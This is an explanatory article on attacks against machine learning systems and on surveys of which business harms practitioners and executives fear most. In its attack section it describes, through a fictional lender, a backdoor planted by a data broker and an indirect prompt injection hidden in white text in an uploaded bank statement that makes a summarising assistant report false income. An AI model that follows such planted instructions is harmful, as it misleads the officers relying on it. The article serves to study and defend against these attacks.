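# How businesses judge the harms of attacks on machine learning: financial loss, wrong decisions, bias and stolen intellectual property

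## What are attacks on machine learning, and what harm can they do to a business?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system is software that handles new cases using patterns found in example data, rather than rules written out by its developers. Lenders use such systems to score borrowers, and email providers use them to catch spam. Because these systems depend on data, they give attackers openings that ordinary software does not. An attacker who can alter the examples can change what the system learns, and one who can only send it inputs and read its answers may still trick it, copy it or find out whose records it learned from.

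The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies them by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It distinguishes predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative systems, which produce content such as text and images. Predictive systems still made up most industrial use when it was written.

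### What a trained model is

A fictional lender scores 100,000 loan applications a year. It keeps records of what each past borrower earned and owed, how long they had held their job, and whether they repaid. Training starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the formula's output fits the known outcomes well. The trained model is the formula with its parameters filled in. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) put this in symbols in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. If f is the formula, X the training records, Y their outcomes and ω the parameters, training looks for the ω that makes f(X, ω) = Y. The aim is for f to also come close to the right answer on records outside the training set.

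After that, the model just estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the lender turns down anyone above a cut-off. Once a year the lender retrains the model on newer loan records, some of which come from outside brokers. Applications arrive through a public website. A price-comparison site requests scores automatically, and loan officers use a language model to summarise the documents that applicants upload. Each of these ordinary arrangements gives someone outside the firm a way to reach one of its models.

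### Six attacks

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model performs badly or as the attacker wishes. Suppose a broker sends a lender records in which defaulted loans are marked as repaid. The lender's next model then learns to approve the kind of borrower it should refuse. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that makes a model worse overall, which routine accuracy checks usually catch, from poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases, which is notoriously hard to defend against. In a real case around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from the mail it received.

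A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The same broker might add invented borrowers to the training data who all repaid their loans and listed the same unusual employer. The model still scores ordinary applicants as before, so its accuracy figures look normal, but anyone who later enters that employer gets a loan. The attacker normally has to tamper with the training data first and then put the pattern in an application.

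In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input that it gets wrong. For example, an applicant who cannot afford a loan finds, by trial and error on the website, which job title and which way of listing his debts bring his score under the cut-off. Much of the research concerns changes to an image that are too small for a person to see, which the attacker computes from the model itself. Attacks in practice look cruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

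Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. This works because the model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. At the lender, an applicant could upload a bank statement with instructions, in white text on a white background, for the summarising assistant to report a steady income and no missed payments. The loan officer would see only the summary. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to get round the operator's limits.

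Membership inference means querying a model to learn whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones. One widely used version uses the model's loss on a record, which measures how far the output is from the true outcome, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss over the training examples. The result can expose private information. If the lender had trained a model only on customers who fell behind with their payments, learning that a named person's record was in the training data would reveal that he or she had fallen behind.

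Model stealing is copying what a model can do, without consent, by training another model on its outputs. The comparison site could send the lender thousands of made-up applications, store the scores, and use both to train its own scoring model. NIST calls this model extraction, a term that also covers attempts to learn a model's internal design and parameters. Some researchers treat stealing and extraction as different attacks, but Grosse and colleagues dropped the distinction in their survey to avoid confusing respondents.

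These attacks can also make one another more effective. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a research review by Wang and Luan (2026), cites experiments in which poisoning made a model much more vulnerable to membership inference. A stolen copy of a model helps the thief recover training data or prepare evasive inputs. But a backdoor can make a later attempt to steal the model less effective.

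Adversarial machine learning concerns attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, so if a thief breaks into the lender's server and steals the model file, NIST leaves that to conventional cybersecurity.

### Attack, effect and harm

An attack, its technical effect on the system, and the harm to the business or its customers are separate things, though surveys often conflate them. A fraud case described by Vassilev and colleagues shows the difference. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me, a face recognition service that verifies identities, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-fraud scheme. The attack was evasion, and its technical effect was a false match between a face and an identity document. The harm was the payment of benefits on false claims. A clerk who stopped the claims at a later step would have prevented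 that harm without improving the face matching.

Computer security specialists classify attacks by their technical effects. An attack on availability makes a system useless or very slow, an attack on integrity makes it produce wrong outputs that the attacker wants, and an attack on confidentiality extracts secrets from it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) classifies poisoning as an attack on availability, backdoors and evasion as attacks on integrity, and membership inference and model stealing as attacks on confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning as an attack on availability if it spoils the whole model and as an attack on integrity if it spoils only selected outputs, which seems more accurate. They also use "privacy" where most security people would say "confidentiality", even when the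 secret is the model itself. Prompt injection can cause all three kinds of damage.

These words describe effects, not harms. A drop in accuracy does no harm until somebody acts on the output. Practitioners mixed the two in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, where damage to the model's performance (an effect) and damage to decision making (a harm) were both among the most common reasons for taking evasion seriously.

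Financial and business damage is money the firm loses or never receives, through fraud, bad loans, extra costs, a damaged reputation or customers who go to a competitor. A wrong decision is an action that the business takes, or lets the system take, based on an output that the attack has falsified. Introduced bias means that the attack makes the system treat some group of people worse than others. Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, but Grosse and colleagues group the word with fairness and ethics. Loss of intellectual property means that someone else can use something the firm built and meant to keep to itself, usually the model. Practitioners also name data breach, in which confidential information about people or the business reaches someone with no right to it.

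Sorted by the harm that tends to come first, the six attacks line up like this:

| Attack | Technical effect | First harm | Harms that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Lower accuracy, or errors on chosen cases | Wrong decisions | Bias, financial loss |
| Backdoor | Chosen output whenever the pattern appears | Wrong decisions | Financial loss |
| Evasion | Wrong output on a crafted input | Wrong decisions | Financial loss, bias |
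| Prompt injection | Model carries out the attacker's instructions | Wrong decisions or data breach, depending on the instructions | Financial loss, loss of intellectual property |
| Membership inference | Presence of a record in the training data leaks | Data breach | Financial loss, for instance through breach of privacy law |
| Model stealing | Somebody else has a working copy | Loss of intellectual property | Financial loss, data breach, further attacks with the copy's help |

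Financial loss appears in every row because nearly any other harm eventually costs money. If a competitor copies the lender's scoring model, the lender loses intellectual property, part of what it spent on building the model, and perhaps some of its customers. Bias and wrong decisions also overlap. Suppose poisoned records lead the model to turn down people from one district who would have repaid. Each refusal is a wrong decision, the pattern of refusals is bias, and the interest the lender never earns is a financial loss. But errors that fall evenly on all applicants are wrong without being biased, and a leaked record may cost the lender very little while doing the customer great harm.

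Adding up survey answers as if each stood for a separate event is therefore risky. One respondent who writes "intellectual property" and another who writes "financial loss" may have the same theft in mind but be naming different harms that result from it.

### Likelihood and impact

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its impact, so a business needs to know how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. Grosse and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires an assessment of both. NIST similarly defines risk by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome.

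The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the probability of an attack in a given period by the loss if it succeeds, which gives the expected loss. An attack with a 1% chance in a year and a loss of $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000, and so does one with a 10% chance and a loss of $100,000. A firm that could not survive losing $1 million will not regard those two as equal, so the product is only a starting point. The formula also requires a monetary value for each harm. Financial losses already have one, but somebody has to choose one for an unfair refusal.

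The likelihood of an attack depends partly on exposure, which is whether outsiders have the access to data, inputs or outputs that the attack needs. If the lender collected all its training data itself instead of taking records from brokers, the poisoning described above would need an insider. Likelihood also depends on the attacker's motive. In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers weigh cost against benefit much as defenders do, and attack only when the benefit is larger. On that view, the lender should expect more attacks from applicants who want a loan than from people curious about its training data, even if an attack of the second kind would embarrass it more.

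Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk to accept, because they think it depends too much on the organisation and the use.

### Security and safety

Models can also fail without an attacker. For example, old repayment records may stop predicting new ones when the economy changes, or a clerk may mislabel a file. In the surveys of practitioners, "security" refers to failures that an attacker causes and "safety" to failures that happen without one, though "safety" has a much wider meaning elsewhere in the debate about AI. NIST's taxonomy covers only security failures and excludes ordinary inaccuracy.

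The harm can be identical in both cases, but its likelihood has to be estimated differently. A flaw that makes the model misjudge one application in 10,000 leads to about ten bad decisions a year for the lender if the errors are random. But a fraudster who works out how to trigger the flaw can apply again and again under different names, and the lender can then no longer use the historical error rate to predict how many bad decisions to expect. The remedies differ too, because stricter control over access to the training data does not help when the economy has changed, and fresher data does not stop a dishonest broker.

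In practice, people find it hard to tell attacks on machine learning from other failures. One respondent to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described something "kind of like a poisoning attack". Because of a badly configured filter, a single family of malicious software had become so common in the training data that the new detection model performed worse than the old one. Another respondent said that a partner firm's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which is poisoning by people authorised to handle the data. Two more, asked about attacks they had experienced, described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

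## Which harms do machine learning practitioners name most?

Practitioners name data breaches most often in the only survey detailed enough for the harms to be counted. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners why particular attacks mattered to them. The answers mentioned a data breach 21 times and no other single harm more than eight times, but that lead disappears if several kinds of business damage count as one harm. Practitioners were asked to rate attacks and explain their ratings, not to rank harms, so the counts come from the explanations. Interviewers in an older, smaller study asked only which attack would hurt most.

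### The attack that would hurt most

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. The team then went through a published list of attacks and asked which single attack would affect the organisation most.

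Poisoning got 10 picks and model stealing got 6. Backdoors got 4, as did model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct information from its training data. Membership inference got 3, and adversarial examples, researchers' usual name for the crafted inputs in an evasion attack, got 2. Another five attacks on the list got none. One was evasion by altering a physical object instead of a file. Kumar and colleagues suggest that no one picked it because the organisations had no cars or drones to worry about.

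These picks add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, and Kumar and colleagues do not explain why. Their breakdown by field also adds up to 29, but their breakdown by size adds up to 28, so they may have counted one organisation twice or left one out of the total. The extra pick matters little because poisoning leads by four. A bigger problem is that they do not say whose answer they recorded when the developer and the security specialist disagreed.

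Kumar and colleagues guess that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and within 24 hours was repeating abuse users had sent it. One financial technology company, which uses machine learning to suggest products to its customers, was "Worried about inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". The company feared wrong decisions, and probably embarrassment too. A large retailer said it would be worrying if someone could reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm, and a bank wanted to protect client and employee information in its models.

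The interviewees talked about harms, but Kumar and colleagues quote only a few of these remarks and do not count them. They also write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, which seems inconsistent with their table. The only privacy attacks that anyone picked, model inversion and membership inference, received 7 picks in total, compared with 10 for poisoning.

The sample leans towards organisations with a professional interest in security. It includes no startups, and most of the organisations operate in the United States or Europe.

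### A survey with a made-up attack

Grosse and colleagues took the attacks for their survey from the top of Kumar and colleagues' list, leaving out model inversion. The questionnaire was anonymous and unpaid. Respondents first named the most pressing security challenges in their daily work, before seeing any mention of attacks that might influence their answers. Later they read short descriptions of five attacks, without the attacks' names: poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing. They rated the relevance of each on a four-level scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or answered that they did not know or did not understand, and then typed a reason.

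Along with the real attacks, respondents rated a fake one in which tampered training data would delete a model that nobody had trained yet. This is impossible, so a respondent who rated it as highly as the others was probably not reading closely or was worried by anything that sounded like an attack.

Most respondents worked on models directly, as machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists. While 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, only 28.7% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience, so "practitioner" is a slightly loose term for the group. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, one of them devoted to a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to fill it in because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant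 to their area. The recruitment method and these refusals probably skewed the sample towards people who take these attacks seriously.

The two studies' results for attacks look like this:

| Attack | Picks as the attack that would affect the organisation most (Kumar and colleagues) | Mean relevance rating (Grosse and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2.37 |
| Evasion | 2 | 1.99 |
| Backdoor | 4 | 1.76 |
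| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Model stealing | 6 | 1.71 |
| Model inversion | 4 | Not asked |
| Made-up attack | Not asked | 0.26 |

The made-up attack worked as a check: some people reported high concern about it, but on average it scored far below every real attack. Poisoning scored clearly higher than backdoors, membership inference and model stealing, while its lead over evasion was borderline (p = 0.05). The differences between those other four attacks were small enough to be due to chance.

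Even poisoning's lead is doubtful, because every respondent saw the attacks in the same order: poisoning, evasion, backdoors, the made-up attack, membership inference and model stealing. If the made-up attack is excluded, the mean ratings never rise from one question to the next. In an appendix, Grosse and colleagues attribute poisoning's high score to respondents getting tired, but add that poisoning may really be the most feared attack. In the body of the paper they present the same result as confirming Kumar and colleagues, but the appendix seems more reliable.

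The averages cover all 139 people, including those who gave no rating. Grosse and colleagues turned the missing ratings into numbers without stating which, so a mean of 2.37 does not mark a point between "irrelevant" and "very relevant". The standard deviation rises from 1.36 for poisoning to 1.81 for membership inference, which could be because more people skipped the later questions or did not understand them. In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues describe the concern they had found in this survey as medium, and the figures are not a sound basis for anything more exact.

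Poisoning comes first in both studies. Model stealing is second in the interviews but shares last place among the real attacks in the survey, while evasion ranks higher in the survey than in the interviews. Chance and fatigue may explain some of these differences, and so may the different questions the studies asked. Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect the organisation most. Grosse and colleagues asked whether a threat was relevant to the respondent's work, which depends on likelihood as well as impact. If outsiders cannot query a firm's model, its engineers may call model stealing irrelevant but still believe it would do more damage than any other attack listed.

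### Counting the harms

Two of the survey's authors read the typed reasons and gave each one or more codes, short labels such as "financial loss" or "hard to defend". They worked separately, compared notes over four rounds, and published counts of the codes on which they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the reasons why an attack was relevant, kappa ranged from 0.62 for model stealing to 0.79 for poisoning. They left out the reasons people gave about backdoors because they considered backdoors too similar to poisoning to add anything.

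For the other four attacks, the harms came out as follows. A dash means that there is no published count.

| Harm | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | – | – | 21 | – | 21 |
| Loss of intellectual property | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 4 | – | – | 8 |
| Financial loss | 3 | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| Bias, unfairness or ethical harm | 3 | 3 | – | – | 6 |
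| Business information leakage | – | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| General business harm | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Profit for a competitor | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Breach of regulations | – | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| *Replies explaining why the attack is relevant* | *69* | *54* | *45* | *45* | *213* |

Some respondents gave very short reasons. One wrote of poisoning: "models inform our decisions. Wrong models imply wrong decisions." Another wrote "stealing IP".

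Data breach has by far the highest count of any single code, at 21. But four other codes all describe damage to the business: financial loss, general business harm, profit for a competitor and business information leakage. Their combined count is 23. Including intellectual property, which is also an asset with a price, brings the total to 31.

If intellectual property stays separate, the harm that ranks first depends on where the six mentions of business information leakage are counted. One respondent who worried about such leakage feared that clients could learn about their competitors by querying the model, which could equally count as a data breach. If all six mentions are counted as data breaches, data breach leads financial loss by 27 to 17. This grouping seems more natural, since the respondent was describing a leak and the money would be lost only later. Still, data breach's lead is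 not very secure, because it depends on how those six mentions are classified.

Wrong decisions could also rank higher. Respondents gave damage to the model's performance as a reason 9 times for poisoning and 11 times for evasion. The table excludes these mentions because they describe an effect rather than a harm, but some of these respondents may have thought the resulting bad decisions too obvious to write down. If all 20 mentions counted as wrong decisions, the total for that harm would be 28.

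#### Codes and people

The totals count codes, and one person can supply several. A single reply could mention both lost money and bias, and respondents explained their views of each attack separately. The eight mentions of wrong decisions may come from eight people, or from only four who gave the same reason for both poisoning and evasion. Likewise, between four and seven people mentioned financial loss. Data breach and intellectual property were each mentioned for only one attack, so their totals, 21 and 8, should be numbers of people. Dividing any of the totals by 139 would not give the share of practitioners who fear that harm.

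Grosse and colleagues probably left out small counts. Their list of codes includes reputational damage and human harm, but they give no figure for either, and the smallest count they give for any reason is three. If they left out every count below three, reputational damage could have two mentions under each of the four attacks, or eight in all, as many as intellectual property. Financial loss could also have up to four more mentions than reported, and intellectual property up to six more. The missing mentions could not move any single code above data breach, but the order of the harms below it is unknown.

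#### Who had the chance to name a harm

Only people who found an attack relevant had a reason to say what harm it would do. As the last row of the table shows, 69 did so for poisoning and 45 for membership inference. Harms of poisoning therefore had more chances to be mentioned, but data breach still came first. Nearly half of the replies about membership inference (21 of 45) mentioned a data breach. At the same rate, 69 replies would have produced about 32 mentions. By comparison, 8 of the 45 replies about model stealing mentioned intellectual property, and only 4 of the 69 about poisoning mentioned wrong decisions.

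Most people who worried about poisoning named none of the harms in the table. The harms under poisoning add up to 10 mentions, so at least 59 of the 69 replies contained none of them. These respondents wrote that the attack applied to their kind of system or that it was hard to defend against, or simply answered "yes".

The wording of the questions probably partly explains this. The description of poisoning began "Altering training data to harm model performance during deployment", and the first sentence of the evasion description ended the same way. Respondents who repeated the point about performance gave a reason without naming a harm. The description of membership inference had an attacker querying the model "to obtain crucial information about the used training data", which is already close to describing a data breach, so respondents only had to agree. The model stealing question mentioned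 copying, which easily brings intellectual property to mind.

There is some evidence that the wording did not create the worry about data. The largest group of codes (52) already concerned data in answers to the opening question, which came before any of these descriptions. Seventeen of the answers were about sensitive data, such as health records, and 11 were about data leaks. Seven mentioned protecting intellectual property. Specific attacks came up less often, with poisoning mentioned seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Many of the answers about data were a word or two long, and Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether they meant privacy, data quality or ordinary break-ins.

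### From attacks to harms

Practitioners who choose the same attack as the most damaging may be worried about different harms, so a ranking of attacks can't be read as a ranking of harms, with poisoning standing for wrong decisions and model stealing for lost intellectual property. For example, two lenders might both choose poisoning, one because its model could grant loans to people who will not repay, and the other because it could be sued if its model started turning down applicants from one district.

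Asking people to choose from a list of attacks can also split the votes for a single harm. In Kumar and colleagues' interviews, someone who most feared the exposure of customer records had to choose between model inversion and membership inference, because each organisation could pick only one attack. The two attacks got 4 and 3 votes. If "data breach" had been on the list, it might have got all seven and taken second place ahead of model stealing.

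The interview picks can be converted into a ranking of harms by counting each attack picked as a vote for the harm that usually comes first after it. Wrong decisions then get 16 votes (from poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples), data breach gets 7 (from model inversion and membership inference) and intellectual property gets 6 (from model stealing). The survey's codes instead put data breach ahead of wrong decisions, by 21 to 8. Both rankings are reconstructed from answers to another question. The survey's ranking deserves more trust because respondents wrote the harms down themselves, but it depends heavily on one question about membership inference.

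Researchers could test this directly by giving practitioners a list of harms with definitions, in random order, and asking how likely each one is, how much it would cost, and which is worst.

### Research since 2024

No study since 2024 appears to have done this, though several come close. In those studies, data leaks often rank at the top when the list includes them.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals. The eight who had experience with neural networks were asked which attack best described the danger to such models. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. All 12 also considered a standard list of six security threats, which describes what an attacker achieves, and they considered information disclosure and data tampering the most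 critical. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, and some participants were recruited at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

Practitioners have also voted on weaknesses in software built on language models. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, published a new top ten for these applications in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the guide, but only about 29 practitioners voted, scoring 20 candidate risks for importance, according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* by Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help to lead the project. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking, and the rest comes from public incident reports, which agree with the vote only weakly.

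Prompt injection came first in the vote, and sensitive information disclosure was also near the top. The vote alone put data and model poisoning in a middle group. Poisoning may rank lower than in the earlier surveys because language models give attackers easier ways to attack, or because prompt injection was not on the older lists. Most of the entries are weaknesses or attacks, and sensitive information disclosure is one of the few that come close to being harms. Its high position fits the survey by Grosse and colleagues, but the voters were comparing it with entries such as excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), not with lost money or biased decisions.

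In a 2026 survey by the publisher O'Reilly, security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). Leaked data is the leading fear here too, but the usual cause would be a careless colleague rather than an attack on a model.

Larger surveys also do not show which harms machine learning practitioners name most. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders about threats and how ready their companies are for them. The World Economic Forum lists data leaks (34%) and the growing capabilities of attackers (29%) as the leading concerns about generative AI for 2026. The year before, attackers' capabilities led by 47% to 22%. A leak is a harm, while a more capable attacker is a possible cause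 of one, so someone who fears that better-equipped attackers will steal data could choose either.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025, with separate questions on probability and severity, as a ranking of harms should have. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing the group's. But the study concerns harm to society as a whole. The five risks that the experts expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome start at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far more than a lender would lose from a stolen scoring model.

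## Who worries more, and do executives rank the harms differently?

Practitioners who have taken a course in adversarial machine learning worry more about attacks than those who have not, as do people who work for IT security firms, though it is not known whether the courses cause the worry. It is harder to tell whether executives rank the harms differently, because the surveys that include them mostly pool their answers with those of their security staff. Data exposure ranks first in these mixed groups, as data breach did among practitioners, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how many answers each person could give.

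### Training in adversarial machine learning

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had taken "a lecture or intense course" in adversarial machine learning. The 40 who had taken one rated all five real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did, and each difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02).

| Attack | Mean rating, 40 people with training | Mean rating, 99 people without |
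|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 (0.95) | 2.17 (1.44) |
| Evasion | 2.65 (1.22) | 1.73 (1.67) |
| Backdoor | 2.38 (1.58) | 1.51 (1.72) |
| Membership inference | 2.40 (1.51) | 1.42 (1.84) |
| Model stealing | 2.35 (1.28) | 1.44 (1.89) |
| Made-up attack | 0.52 (1.96) | 0.15 (1.79) |

The two groups rated the made-up attack about equally (p = 0.33), so the people with training were not simply alarmed by anything that sounded technical.

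Part of the gap may come from missing ratings, since people without training are more likely to give no rating. The averages include these missing ratings at an unstated value, but the regression table for another question has a category of −1, below the lowest real answer. If Grosse and colleagues used −1 here too, 27 missing ratings among the 99 people without training would explain the whole gap for model stealing, even if the rest rated it as the trained group did. The standard deviation would then be about 1.85, close to the reported 1.89. The same calculation for poisoning gives a standard deviation of 1.73, well above the reported 1.44, so people without training probably did rate poisoning lower.

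A background in machine learning generally had a weaker link with concern. The 114 respondents with this background rated evasion and membership inference clearly higher than the other 25 did, but not the remaining attacks. Grosse and colleagues also compared 48 people in technical roles with 91 in non-technical ones and found similar ratings for every attack. They may have swapped the two labels, since engineers, researchers and data scientists alone came to about 90 people, but that would not change the result.

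### Employers, past attacks and expected attacks

The fifteen respondents who worked for IT security firms gave higher average ratings than everyone else to backdoors (3.0 vs. 1.6), evasion (2.73 vs. 1.9) and membership inference (2.6 vs. 1.6). They also rated poisoning higher, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.06), and there was no clear difference for model stealing. This is roughly what one would expect of people whose products include malware detectors and spam filters, which attackers have reason to fool.

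Grosse and colleagues also expected the 18 healthcare workers to worry more about membership inference, because they handle patient data. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.7), but they warn that their test could have missed a real one in a group that small.

Having experienced an attack did not predict concern about any of the five, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The question asked whether people had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and several of the 24 who said yes described ordinary break-ins, such as strangers using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Experiencing a break-in like that gives someone no particular reason to fear poisoning.

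Respondents' expectations of an attack mattered more. Those who thought an attack on their AI systems likely in the next 12 months rated poisoning (p = 0.002) and evasion (p = 0.003) as more relevant. But each person judged both likelihood and relevance within a few minutes, so a pessimist would rate both high.

Women rated model stealing and backdoors lower than men did. Grosse and colleagues had expected women to be at least as concerned, and suggest that women may work on different applications. The comparison included only 20 women.

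Grosse and colleagues ran about 36 tests of who rates the five real attacks higher, and 14 were significant. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold, so the general pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. But a single result with a p-value just under 0.05 could easily be luck.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Grosse and colleagues call the link between knowledge and concern a chicken-and-egg problem. A course may make people worry by showing them how an attack works, but people who already worry have more reason to take the course. Something else could also cause both. For example, engineers at a fraud-detection company have real attackers to think about, and the company may also pay for their training. The recruitment could have had a similar effect, because people who join an online community for testing models against attacks are probably both better trained and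 more worried than most.

A questionnaire that each person fills in once cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to measure concern before and after a course, preferably with a comparison group that takes the course later.

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment by Kakkad and colleagues with 15 students. The students tried two capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players manipulate a system to reveal a hidden code. In the first, they had to type sentences to train a text classifier until it was confident enough, and 12 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it mistook one kind of cookie for something else, and none succeeded. Afterwards, more students than before disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated.

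That is a change in awareness, which is not quite the same as worry. The students had also volunteered as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and they had just spent up to half an hour on tasks set by researchers who thought the two subjects were related. The study had no comparison group.

Kakkad and colleagues also looked at background and concern among the 12 professionals in their other survey, and concluded that people with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no difference. Their own appendix does not support this conclusion, which seems to agree with the larger survey.

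The tabulated answers are about how relevant security is to machine learning, not how worried people are. Of the seven people with a security education, one answered "extremely relevant" and six "moderately relevant". Of the five without, three answered "extremely relevant". If anything, the people who had studied security rated it less relevant.

Kakkad and colleagues also miscalculated their p-values. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a table at least as unlikely as the one observed. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all such tables, but they reported only the probability of the observed table, which is never larger than that sum. For security education, the correct p-value is about 0.07 instead of 0.035, so it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. For years of work in security, it is about 0.8 instead of 0.017, which is no evidence of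 a link. The table that appears to cover machine learning education also gives about 0.07, and in that table the people with the education were more likely to answer "extremely relevant". With only 12 respondents, we can learn little from these results about professionals in general.

Two older studies suggest why concern is hard to measure in people who know little about the subject. Boenisch and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners and found low awareness of security, though those who developed models were more aware than those who only applied them. Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners, many of whom did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary security threats. If an engineer sees a stolen password and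 a poisoned dataset as one problem, a high rating for poisoning could reflect concern about either.

### What executives and security staff fear

The respondents in the largest recent surveys were security staff, from analysts to executives. The questions were about AI in general, including chatbots that employees use, so the answers cover much more than attacks on a firm's own models.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025 for *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025). Google commissioned and paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts handled the data. Data exposure was the top security concern for 52% of respondents, regulatory compliance for 16%, damage to model integrity for 12% and data poisoning for 10%.

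Darktrace, a company that sells AI-based security products, ran a survey with AimPoint Group in October and November 2025. In the resulting report, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, the leading concerns about AI are exposure of sensitive data (61%), violations of data security and privacy rules (56%) and misuse of AI tools (51%). Risks to model integrity, such as poisoning, rank sixth out of eight at 34%.

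#### One answer or several

The share of respondents worried about model integrity is nearly three times as high in Darktrace's survey as in the Cloud Security Alliance's, but most of that difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. The alliance's four percentages add up to 90%, which suggests that each person chose one answer. Google Cloud's summary, *The State of AI Security & Governance*, also describes data exposure as the "primary" risk for the 52%. Darktrace's eight percentages add up to 332%, so its respondents must have chosen more than three concerns each on average.

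Suppose ten managers at the fictional lender all fear leaked customer records most and poisoned training data almost as much. If each may give one answer, data leaks get 100% and poisoning gets nothing. If each may give two, both get 100%, though the managers' worries are the same. A single-choice question records only each person's top worry, while a multiple-choice question shows how many people worry about each harm at all.

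The answer options also affect the comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance listed model integrity and data poisoning separately, although poisoning is one way to damage a model's integrity, so people with the same concern may have been divided between the two. Their combined share of 22% is fairer to compare with Darktrace's 34%. On that basis, data exposure leads by more than two to one in the Cloud Security Alliance survey and by less than two to one in Darktrace's.

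The Cloud Security Alliance takes the low figures for model integrity and poisoning as a sign that many organisations overlook threats specific to AI. The question cannot show this because respondents could choose only one answer, and someone who put data exposure first may also be paying plenty of attention to poisoning. The options also overlap. Attackers can use prompt injection to get at confidential data, so someone who fears prompt injection could reasonably choose "data exposure".

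Percentages also depend on which answers the publisher counts as concern. Darktrace reports that 44% of respondents are "extremely or very concerned" about the security of outside language models such as ChatGPT. Including those who are moderately concerned would raise the figure to 76%.

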